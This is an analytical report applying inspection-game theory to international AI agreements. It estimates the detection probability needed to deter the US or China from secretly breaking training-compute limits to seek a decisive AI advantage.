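# The detection probability needed to deter a state from secretly seeking decisive AI advantage

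## Deterring a state under an AI agreement

Several research groups have proposed that states agree to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit strategic nuclear arms. Some fear that developers will lose control of a very capable system, while others worry more about war between countries racing to build one. Each party to such an agreement needs assurance that the others are not secretly violating it, and deterrence can provide some of that assurance. Even if no other party trusts it, a government has a reason to comply if it expects its rivals to catch a violation and expects to end up worse off as a result.

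Tax authorities and arms inspectors rely on the same logic. Deterrence is harder with AI because a state that cheats successfully might become too strong for anyone to punish.

### What an agreement would restrict

Training an AI model takes a vast number of calculations on specialised chips, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many proposals begin by limiting that count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low, since by the paper's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much.

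Their draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) or that would make violations harder to find. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a cap on training runs would become less effective if research on them continued freely. Member states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones as factories produce them.

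A state could break such rules by running a forbidden training job in a data centre that inspectors know about. It could also build a data centre that is itself a violation, because it is too large or undeclared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate violations because the evidence for each is different. A *covert project* is the hidden chips, people and facilities behind a serious attempt. A *breakout* is a state's secret advance beyond the agreed limits to gain a decisive advantage before others respond.

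Some proposals stop short of a ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a weaker agreement in which both countries keep developing AI but declare every large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, falls somewhere between that agreement and a ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it as follows. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

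All three take an agreement between the United States and China as the reference case. Most frontier development happens in those two countries, and neither could hold it back for long alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a two-country deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In practice, an agreement would therefore need other states as well. The two-country case is still the right place to start because it isolates the problem of one strong state trying to deter another.

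The United States and China have held official talks on AI, but neither government has announced a cap on training runs or a right to inspect. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no written statement from the meeting includes this point (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting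 with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In the week of the meeting, Washington tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Decisive AI advantage

A *decisive AI advantage* is a lead in AI large enough that rivals could no longer resist or punish the state that holds it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* whether the first project to build a superintelligent system could get far enough ahead to shape the future alone. He called the lead it would need a "decisive strategic advantage", and his standard was complete world domination. The definition here is weaker, since a state can put itself beyond punishment without ruling anyone else. Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a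 similar notion in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where they describe winning an AI race as reaching a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe on the way.

A lead in AI does not by itself give a state a decisive advantage. In one example from Gan's model, a country that trails by six months cheats from the first day of a three-year pause while the leader waits. The cheating country overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader restarts on schedule and still gets first to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Whether the cheating country gained anything decisive depends on what it could do with its lead in the meantime, and Gan says his model does not settle this.

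Nobody knows whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage. For deterrence, what a government believes about this matters more than whether it is right, because it decides whether to cheat based on what it expects to gain. Some leaders at least talk as if AI would give the winner a decisive advantage. At a news conference on 20 November, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's term for AI), a remark that Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) takes from CBS News. A slogan is weak evidence of what a government would risk, but it does suggest that philosophers are no longer the only people who believe in decisive advantage.

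Daley argues that a leading state that expects its lead to be durable and decisive has no incentive to join a monitoring scheme, since early warning would only help its rival. His bargain works when neither side is sure that a lead would last. But a state can sign while it is unsure and change its mind years later, when its laboratories report something new. The agreement then has to withstand a temptation to cheat that did not exist when the parties negotiated it.

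### The payoffs from complying and cheating

Suppose each of two states can either comply or break out in secret. Gan lays out the possible results in a two-by-two table, which looks like this with the two states labelled A and B:

| | B complies | B breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | Both keep the agreement. Each gets C. | A waits while B pulls ahead. A gets S, B gets T. |
| A breaks out | A pulls ahead while B waits. A gets T, B gets S. | Both race. Each gets R. |

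C is what an agreement is worth when it works. Neither side gains on the other, neither pays for a crash programme, and the danger of a disaster is at its lowest. T goes to a state that breaks out and meets no answer, so that it ends up in control. S is the other end of that story: the state kept its word and now lives on its rival's terms. R is the value of an open race, which is expensive and dangerous and which either side might win. (Game theory textbooks often use R for the reward of mutual cooperation. Here it stands for the race.)

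Gan assumes that both states rank these T > C > R > S, and gives an example with numbers. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered. The chance of an AI catastrophe, which wipes out everything of value, is 10 percent if nobody advances, 20 percent if one country does and 40 percent if both do. An active programme costs 0.8 and a pause costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

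- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan concedes that he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control, so his example can only illustrate how the factors combine. In it, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from money saved. Both governments could understand this and sincerely want the agreement, yet still gain by cheating. A country that breaks out while its rival complies doubles the risk of catastrophe and spends an extra 0.6, but it also takes the half of control its rival would otherwise have had, for a net gain of 0.7.

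A government also has reason to race if it suspects that its rival is already cheating, because racing then gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. So without monitoring, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the logic further. It argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because everyone bears the risk of extinction, only the winner gets the prize, and states regard certain defeat as worse than likely catastrophe. This explains well why no state wants to be the one left waiting, but it is less convincing as a case against agreements. The fear of certain defeat is a fear of S, and a state does not face S if it would learn of a breakout in time to respond. The temptation of T remains, and its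 strength depends on the numbers.

With other numbers the dilemma can disappear. If states think the danger of catastrophe is very small, they may both prefer racing to a pause, which leaves no agreement to cheat on. An author's comment under *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* raises this possibility. At the other extreme, the race looks so dangerous that cheating loses its appeal. Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of winning at 1.5, and assume that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe 10 percent of the time. A state should then cheat only if it thinks that moving first gives it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If the chance of catastrophe rises above one third, even certain victory is not worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie somewhat doubt this last result, rightly, because a state sure of winning could give up part of its lead to go more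 carefully. Deterrence is needed between these extremes, where governments fear a race enough to sign an agreement but value victory enough to be tempted to cheat.

### Detection, deterrence and prevention

People who discuss verification often confuse three aims that need different amounts of effort. *Detection* means finding out that a state has broken the rules. *Deterrence* means that the state decides not to break them because the likely result is worse for it than complying. *Prevention* means that an attempt to break them fails.

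The verification literature mostly studies detection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying. Verification methods range from satellite images to chips that report their own use. Detecting a violation deters a state only if its rival finds out in time to respond and is willing to do so. Daley points out that a regime which discovers a forbidden training run only after the developers have finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". In Gan's example, the only response is to restart the race, and the threat to do so is credible because R is higher than S. If the rival would rather wait than race, the threat is not credible, even if the rival can detect violations reliably.

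Preventing a breakout takes far more monitoring than deterring one. In Gan's example, a country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not. With a 32 percent chance of timely detection, cheating yields 2.5 on average, the same as complying, so any higher chance should deter it. But a country could easily cheat anyway, because its leaders might value control more than their rivals had guessed, or overrate their ability to hide. At that level of monitoring, it would still succeed 68 percent of the time. On Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in his example would accept. An agreement that both sides would accept may therefore deter a breakout without being able to stop one.

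States could also try to prevent a breakout directly, through sabotage or through rules built into AI chips. The doctrine known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of sabotage. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with a tamper-resistant processor that would block forbidden work. They also warn that if one state found a reliable way around this restriction, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheating state could gain a larger lead than under an agreement that relied on inspection alone. An inspection agreement, however, leaves both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could set off a very fast race.

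Deterrence is thus the aim for which a definite detection probability makes sense, and governments have negotiated over something similar before. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than estimates by seismic experts. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The payoffs C, T, R and S at least provide a starting point other than instinct for working out how likely timely detection must be before a state that sees AI as decisive chooses to comply.

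## The required detection probability in inspection games

Calculating the required detection probability from payoffs takes a model of a state deciding whether to cheat while someone else tries to catch it. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Its players are an inspector with too few resources to check everything and an inspectee who has to follow a rule but might gain by breaking it. The inspectee knows the inspector's limits and plans around them, so the problem differs from looking for faulty parts on a production line.

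### How inspection games began

Mathematicians began to study these games in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, analysed an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be either earthquakes or secret nuclear tests.

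An inspector with a limited number of inspections has to decide when to use them. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspectee gains as much from a successful violation as it loses if caught. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the inspectee can safely violate in the other. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives general formulas for games of this kind, which imply that the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of one third. This is below one half because the inspection can deter a later violation only if it hasn't been used yet.

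Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the later history into three phases. Until 1968 most studies dealt with a test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of that year shifted attention to accounting for nuclear material, which required more statistics. From 1985 researchers had to address far-reaching treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and the apparent failure of nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea.

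Much of this work assumes that a violation will occur and studies how to detect it soonest. The answer then depends only on technical quantities, such as how often an inspection misses a violation. Whether a state will violate at all also depends on what it wants, as Akira Okada points out in his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). The required detection probability therefore always depends on a political judgement about what the state wants, even if the formula looks exact.

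### The basic condition

Take a state that expects its rival to comply. If it complies too, it gets C. If it breaks out, its rival finds out in time with probability p, and the state ends up with C − L. Otherwise it gets T, which equals C + G. The condition for complying follows in a few lines:

- Complying is worth C.
- Cheating is worth p(C − L) + (1 − p)(C + G), which simplifies to C + G − p(G + L).
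- Complying is worth at least as much when C ≥ C + G − p(G + L).
- Taking C from both sides and rearranging gives p(G + L) ≥ G.
- So the state complies when p ≥ G/(G + L).

The expression on the right is the required detection probability, p*. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention, but writes it as an upper limit on the probability that inspectors miss a violation. Gan's example has a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5, so p* is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, as before.

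The required detection probability depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so an analyst must estimate how many times larger the gain is than the loss, but doesn't need to put an absolute value on world domination. From here on, worked numbers without a cited source are this report's own calculations from invented inputs.

| Gain divided by loss (G/L) | Required detection probability (p*) | Largest tolerable chance of escaping |
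|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

American intelligence agencies once graded verification on a similar scale. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports that Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described it in 1979. "High confidence" meant a 90 to 100 percent chance of detection, and "low" meant 10 to 50 percent. By the formula, a 50 percent chance deters only a state that stands to lose at least as much as it could gain, and a 10 percent chance deters only one that stands to lose at least nine times what it could gain. Even a 90 percent chance, the bottom of the high-confidence range, fails to deter a state whose potential gain is more than nine times its potential loss.

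When p* rises from 91 to 99 percent (second column), the share of covert projects that inspectors can miss while still deterring them falls from one in eleven to one in a hundred (third column). If the gain keeps growing while the loss stays the same, p* approaches 100 percent without reaching it, and each tenfold increase in the gain cuts the tolerable chance of escape to about a tenth. This makes AI a hard case if the gain, G, is as large as some governments believe (the size of G for AI is a separate matter).

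For some states, no detection probability is high enough to deter cheating. If being caught is exactly as good as complying, L is zero, and even certain detection leaves the state indifferent. If being caught is better than complying, L is negative, and the state gains by cheating whether or not it is caught. Even a state that is not risk-seeking may prefer an open race to complying if it sees the agreement as slow defeat because the terms keep it in second place. Only a better agreement or a harsher penalty can deter such states.

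The formula applies when a state is sure its rival will comply, and a state that doubts this is harder to deter. In Gan's example, suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is breaking out and will get away with it. Complying is then worth an average of 1.55, which is 2.5 half the time and 0.6 the other half. Cheating is worth 1.0 if the rival is also cheating and 3.2 − 2.2p if it is not. The required detection probability therefore rises from 32 to 50 percent. If the government puts the chance of a successful breakout by its rival above 79 percent, it will cheat even when it is certain to be caught. Each side's monitoring therefore deters the rival and also gives its own government the confidence to comply.

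### When the cheater keeps its gain

The basic condition assumes that timely detection wipes out the gain. Often it does not. Avenhaus gives an everyday example from the Munich transport system, where a passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare whether or not an inspector turns up, and pays a fine if one does. Call the penalty P. Cheating is now worth C + G − pP, and the state or passenger complies when

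p ≥ G/P.

For a fare of €4 and a fine of €60, inspectors have to check about one passenger in 15. Avenhaus reports that the actual figures in Munich came close to satisfying his condition, although the city treasurer complained that fines covered only half of what the inspectors cost. He suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors.

A fine can easily be fifteen times a bus fare. It is much harder to think of a penalty fifteen times as bad as a decisive advantage is good. If the gain is 10 and the penalty 20, the required probability is 50 percent. A penalty of 11 requires 91 percent. A penalty of 8 requires 125 percent, which is impossible, so a state would cheat in full view. (The basic formula gives the same results, because a state that keeps its gain when caught has a net loss of only P − G.)

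This condition applies to Daley's case, in which a training run is discovered only after the developers have copied the model. Nobody can confiscate what the state has learned, so the penalty has to outweigh its full value. Early detection denies the state that gain, so a modest penalty is enough. For this reason, *Timely inspection and deterrence* counts a violation as caught only if inspectors find it within a "critical time".

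### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose this happens to a complying state with probability a, and that a false accusation ends the agreement just as a true one does. Complying is then worth only C − aL. Setting this against the value of cheating gives

p ≥ (G + aL)/(G + L), which is the same as p* + a(1 − p*).

When the gain and loss are equal, a false-alarm probability of 10 percent raises the required detection probability from 50 to 55 percent. When the gain is ten times the loss, it rises only from 90.9 to 91.8 percent. False alarms hardly change the incentive to cheat when the prize is large, because the state's main reason to cheat is the prize rather than the risk of being falsely accused.

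False alarms do more damage to the agreement itself. A 5 percent risk each year gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false accusation in ten years, and a government might refuse to sign if it faced those odds. Avenhaus also allows for false alarms that harm a state less than real detection would. If an accused state can clear itself by admitting inspectors and suffers only a fifth of the loss, the extra term also shrinks to a fifth. It is therefore worth having a procedure for resolving suspicions before deciding how sensitive the monitoring should be.

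O'Neill argues that a detection probability is meaningless without the false-alarm probability, because an inspector who announced a violation whatever the evidence would detect every real one. A proper description of a monitoring system gives the whole curve of possible trade-offs between the two. A government that demands more proof before it accuses gets fewer false alarms but misses more violations.

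### When an undetected project might fail

So far a state that escapes detection always wins. A covert project could also go unnoticed and achieve nothing, because it was too small or because its researchers followed the wrong idea. Let f be the chance that an undetected project gives the state a decisive advantage, and suppose that failure costs nothing. The average gain from escaping detection is then fG, and the condition becomes

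p ≥ fG/(fG + L).

If the gain from success is ten times the loss from being caught, a one-in-five chance of success lowers the required detection probability from 91 to 67 percent. If failure also brings a loss half as large as being caught does, the requirement falls to about 62 percent.

So an agreement can deter cheating by making a covert project easier to find or less likely to work. Tight control of chips may do both, since a project that starts with fewer chips is weaker even if nobody detects it. But deterrence depends on the cheating government's own estimate of f. A project director who wants a budget has an incentive to promise success, and whatever the project's true odds, a leader who believes that promise needs a 91 percent chance of detection to be deterred.

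### Penalties, inspections and commitment

A high detection probability costs money and intrudes on the other side, so an inspector would like to do without it. Inspection games have an odd consequence here. Take an inspection that always finds a violation if there is one, and give the players these payoffs, with the inspectee's first:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
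| Inspectee complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Inspectee violates | −1, −2 | 2, −10 |

If the inspectee is sure to comply, the inspector does better not to inspect, because that saves the cost of inspecting. If the inspector is sure not to inspect, the inspectee violates, and the inspector would then do better to inspect. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) is mixed, meaning that both players choose at random with specific probabilities.

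The inspector has to inspect with a probability that leaves the inspectee indifferent between violating and complying. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, that probability is two thirds, which equals p*. The inspectee has to violate with a probability that leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, which is one in nine. If the punishment is four times as heavy, so that the inspectee gets −4 when caught, the inspector needs to inspect only one third of the time. The inspectee still violates one time in nine, because the inspector's payoffs have not changed.

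The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded that heavier penalties change how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) cites his result, but in its formula violations fall as the fine rises, because the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspecting more attractive. An inspector under an arms agreement usually earns nothing by punishing, and may suffer from it. If the inspector's loss from responding to a violation rises from 1 to 4 in the example above, the inspectee violates one time in six. Restarting an AI race is this kind of punishment, since it hurts both sides.

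Better technology can have a similar effect. One of several paradoxes that Wittman (1989) lists in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* is that better verification technology will be used less often. In the original example, an inspector whose visits uncover only 80 percent of violations has to inspect 83 percent of the time. If visits uncover every violation, inspecting 67 percent of the time gives the same overall chance of detection and is enough.

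These results change if the inspector moves first. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compare a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the inspector announces a strategy and binds itself to it. When both choose at once, the inspectee is not certain to comply in any equilibrium. An inspector that commits in advance can make compliance certain if its inspections detect violations well enough, and in general neither side is worse off.

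In the example above, an inspector who promises to inspect slightly more than two thirds of the time gives cheating a negative expected payoff. The inspectee therefore complies and gets 0, the same as its average payoff in the mixed equilibrium. The inspector loses about 0.67 on inspections, compared with 1.11 in the mixed equilibrium. Heavier penalties also become useful, because they let the inspector promise fewer inspections and still deter violations. The inspections must be good because, if each has only a 60 percent chance of finding a violation, even constant inspection cannot raise the detection probability to two thirds.

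The weak point is that the promise has to be credible. Once the other side complies, every inspection finds nothing, and a finance ministry will ask why it should keep paying for them. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) admits that an inspector in this position would do best to quietly give up verification, but assumes that it follows through. A treaty can help by fixing the number of inspections and assigning them to a permanent agency with its own budget. However, a fixed number brings back Dresher's problem. In von Stengel's version with a committed inspector, the inspectee complies only while inspections remain. With two periods and one inspection, the inspector uses it in the first period a third of the time, which leaves the inspectee free to cheat in the second. An AI agreement would do better to promise an ongoing rate of inspection instead of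 a fixed total.

### A partner of unknown type

An inspector can calculate p* only if it knows what the other side wants. Weissenberger, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote his paper in January 1991, when American officials could not tell whether the Soviet Union had changed permanently. He imagined a treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests. The inspecting country, Blue, measures each explosion and challenges its partner, Red, if the reading exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also produces more false alarms.

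Blue thinks that Red may be one of three types:

- A *complier* prefers to keep the treaty whether or not anyone checks.
- A *deterrable* state would like to cheat, but complies if the monitoring is good enough.
- A *violator* cheats under every threshold that Blue could choose.

There are two kinds of violator. The first would rather cheat and face a challenge than comply in peace, which is the case where the loss is at or below zero. The second fears being caught, but its p* is higher than the detection probability Blue's equipment can achieve. The second kind is the important one for AI, because a deterrable state becomes one as soon as news from its laboratories makes the prize look large enough.

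Blue's best threshold depends on the probability it assigns to each type of Red. Suppose Blue scores 1 when Red complies and goes unchallenged, 0.5 for a false accusation, 0.3 for a caught violation, and 0 for an undetected one. At the threshold that just deters a deterrable Red, Blue wrongly challenges a complying Red 20 percent of the time. If there are no undeterrable violators, Red always complies at that threshold and Blue scores 0.9 on average. Without verification, Blue scores 1 against a complier and 0 against a deterrable Red. Verification therefore gives Blue a higher average score if Blue believes the chance that Red is deterrable is above 10 percent.

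If Red will either comply or violate whatever Blue does, deterrence achieves nothing, and verification helps only if Blue can limit the damage once it knows of a violation. If the system catches 60 percent of violations, Blue should verify when it thinks the chance that Red is a violator is above 36 percent. Weissenberger generally advises setting the threshold for deterrence when Red is likely enough to be deterrable. Otherwise, Blue should stop trying to influence Red and set the threshold by weighing missed violations against false alarms. He finds that forgoing verification is strictly the best choice only if catching a violation does nothing to reduce the harm. That condition seems unlikely to hold for a nuclear test, but it could well hold for an AI breakout found too late, in which case monitoring would have value only as a deterrent.

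Blue also loses much more by setting the threshold slightly too high than by setting it slightly too low. In the example, Blue scores 0.9 if Red is just deterred. If the threshold is very slightly too high, Red violates and Blue scores less than 0.2. Setting it slightly too low adds only a few false alarms. Weissenberger concludes that some caution is natural, which in practice means aiming above p* rather than at it.

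How far above depends on the quality of the equipment. Weissenberger illustrates this with a family of curves in which the chance of catching a violation and the chance of correctly clearing a complying state, each raised to the same power, add up to 1. A higher power represents a better system. Suppose a false accusation harms Red as much as a true one. With a power of 2 and a gain equal to the loss, the system just deters Red at 60 percent detection and 20 percent false alarms. With a gain ten times the loss, the same system needs 98 percent detection, which it can reach only by wrongly accusing complying states 82 percent of the time, and no agreement would survive that. With a power of 10, Blue can deter the same Red at 91 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. When the gain is large, inspectors therefore cannot make up for poor equipment by making accusations more readily.

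O'Neill looks at a related situation in which the inspector does not know how badly the other side wants to cheat. In one of his examples, a better detection system cuts the probability of cheating from 53 to 12 percent. Yet when the system signals guilt, the inspector is only 50 percent confident that the other side cheated, down from 63 percent, because it knows that few states would dare to cheat against such a good system and so suspects an error. In another example, a better system raises cheating slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, because the inspector uses the improvement to avoid false accusations and the other side takes advantage of its caution. Both sides still prefer the better system. The examples are contrived to prove what is possible, and O'Neill says his model is not meant for numerical predictions. Still, they are a reason to judge an AI agreement by what the inspecting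 government will do with an ambiguous reading as well as by the accuracy of its sensors.

### Objections to the model

Officials and political scientists have often complained that game theorists treat every signatory as a potential cheat, even after it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus replies that the only way to show that compliance is stable is to show that a state would get less by deviating than by complying. The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish that governments decide the way the model describes.

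A state may not act as a single decision-maker, because the gain from a breakout and the loss from being caught may fall on different people. A security service could win influence from a covert project while the trade ministry bears the sanctions. If either of two agencies can start a project without the other's consent, monitoring has to deter the more tempted one. If their gain-to-loss ratios are 1 and 10, this requires a detection probability of 91 percent. If both have to agree, deterring the less tempted one is enough, which requires only 50 percent. An agreement is therefore safer when a covert project needs many offices to cooperate, and involving more people also raises the chance that someone talks.

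The inspecting side may also be divided. O'Neill notes that two groups can reasonably disagree about the same evidence because they started with different views of the other country. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if the other side is cheating as if it is not. Someone who had put the chance of cheating at 1 percent should raise it to 9 percent, while someone who had put it at 20 percent should raise it to 71 percent. If the first person is in charge, the government does not act on the finding. For deterrence, p has to be the chance that a government finds a violation in time and acts on it. If the gain is ten times the loss, a government that would act on only 90 percent of true findings cannot deter its rival, even if its monitoring system never misses a violation.

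The state being watched also has to believe that the probability of detection is high. Secret intelligence sources may catch a violator, but they deter only if the violator suspects that they exist. Governments have good reasons to hide such sources, since a rival who knows how they work can evade them. Visible inspections have an advantage here, even if they find less. A government could also announce how good its monitoring is without explaining how it works, though its rival may think it is bluffing.

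A more basic objection is to the formula's use of expected value. If G is 10 times L and the detection probability is 91 percent, the formula treats a breakout as a break-even bet, with a ten-in-eleven chance of losing 1 and a one-in-eleven chance of winning 10. A cautious leader would refuse that bet, and one who expects to lose power anyway might take it even at worse odds. Defenders of the model can answer that G and L measure how strongly a government prefers one gamble to another, so they already reflect its attitude to risk. That answer preserves the formula but makes G and L hard to estimate, because the only way to learn them is to watch governments choose between similar gambles, and no government has faced this one.

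Kolokoltsov and colleagues drop the assumption that people calculate rationally. In their model, people in a large population copy whoever seems to be doing better, so cheating spreads or dies out depending on how well cheaters seem to do. This may describe tax evasion well, but it does not transfer easily to a handful of powerful states, which would have no earlier breakouts to copy and might never get a second try.

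The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody knows the payoffs. A detection probability of 91 percent deters every state whose gain is at most ten times its loss, and no others. The requirement rises to 95 percent if the true ratio is 20 and to 98 percent if it is 50, which lowers the tolerable chance of escaping detection from 9 percent to 2 percent. Inspectors would need to know the ratio to within a factor of two or so to judge whether their system was good enough, but estimates of what a decisive AI advantage is worth differ by far more than that.

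## The gain from a decisive advantage

Nobody can measure G, because no state has yet won a decisive advantage through AI. Analysts can still work out what a government would have to believe for the gain to be large, then look for signs that governments believe it. Two published models help with the first task, though their results seem to conflict. In one, a large enough prize makes deterrence impossible. In the other, the required detection probability levels off near 70 percent however large the prize becomes. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what each state would have under the agreement and how dangerous a race would be.

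### How much more winning is worth

Aarne and Petrie measure everything against the agreement, which they value at 1 for each side. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth U(W). Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. A state then keeps the agreement when

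U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Their example, with U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, limits P(W|D) to 1/(1.5 × 0.9), which is the 74 percent given earlier.

They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D) once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). The threshold should be 1 − 1/U(W), which follows from setting P(W|D) to 1 in the condition. The two expressions agree when U(W) is 2, but the correct threshold is 33 percent instead of 67 when U(W) is 1.5, and 67 percent instead of 33 when U(W) is 3. The printed threshold has the relationship backwards, since it implies that a bigger prize makes an agreement easier to keep.

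P(W|D) depends on detection. Suppose that timely detection restarts the race at even odds, and that a state which escapes detection is certain to win. P(W|D) is then 1 − p/2, and the condition turns into a required detection probability. With P(doom) at 10 percent, the results are:

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays | Required detection probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|
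| 1.2 | 93% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 52% |
| 2 | 56% | 89% |
| 3 | 37% | None is high enough |

Deterrence becomes impossible when U(W) passes 2.2. At that point an even race is worth as much as the agreement, so a state loses nothing if its rival detects its secret effort.

The required detection probability therefore depends heavily on U(W), a number that comes from judgement alone. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources linearly, so that twice as much was twice as good, would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on the share it expected to hold under the agreement. A state that was nearly content with what it had would have a U(W) close to 1. In a two-country agreement, a value above 2 means that the winner takes something from third countries as well as from its rival. If the United States and China each expected a quarter of the world's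 resources and valued them linearly, U(W) would be 4, and both would prefer an even race to the agreement. Few leaders are likely to think this way, since a government can get most of what it wants for its citizens without controlling the rest of the world.

The 10 percent figure for P(doom) is slightly better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That estimate covers futures with and without international coordination, so Aarne and Petrie reason that the figure for an uncoordinated race should be higher. They add that governments that thought the danger was very low would be unlikely to negotiate. This is a reasonable assumption about governments when they sign an agreement, but they can become less worried later. Deterrence also depends on leaders' estimates, and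 the survey covered researchers.

A state would presumably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines, and Aarne and Petrie accept that valuing both outcomes at zero is unrealistic. If being conquered is worth 0.3 instead, the state has less to fear from a restarted race, so the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 52 to 65 percent in their example.

### Why danger limits the temptation

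Gan's payoffs separate the value of survival (Y) from the additional value of full strategic control (Z), which U(W) combines. When Y is 1, Z is 4 and a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the required detection probability is 32 percent.

A state that sees AI as decisive presumably puts Z well above 4. With everything else unchanged, the gain and loss are

- G = 0.35Z − 0.7
- L = 0.15Z + 0.9

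When Z is below 2, a state has no incentive to cheat. The detection probability needed to deter cheating is 54 percent at Z = 10, 62 percent at Z = 20, and 68 percent at Z = 100. It never passes 70 percent, because the potential loss grows along with the gain. A state that restarts the race risks its own half of control, and its 40 percent chance of losing everything is a larger expected loss when Z is higher.

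The levelling off also depends on the equal split. Since the agreement preserves half of control for each country, winning can never be worth more than about twice as much as complying. In the other model's terms, U(W) cannot rise far above 2. A government with Z = 4 would accept up to a 40 percent chance of destruction in order to turn half of control into all of it. With Z = 20 it would accept 48 percent, and no value of Z takes the figure past 50. Raising Z further hardly changes how such a government gambles. (Even Z = 4 describes a fairly reckless one. A government that would accept no more than a 10 percent chance of destruction has a Z of only 0.25, and nothing in the example would tempt it to cheat.)

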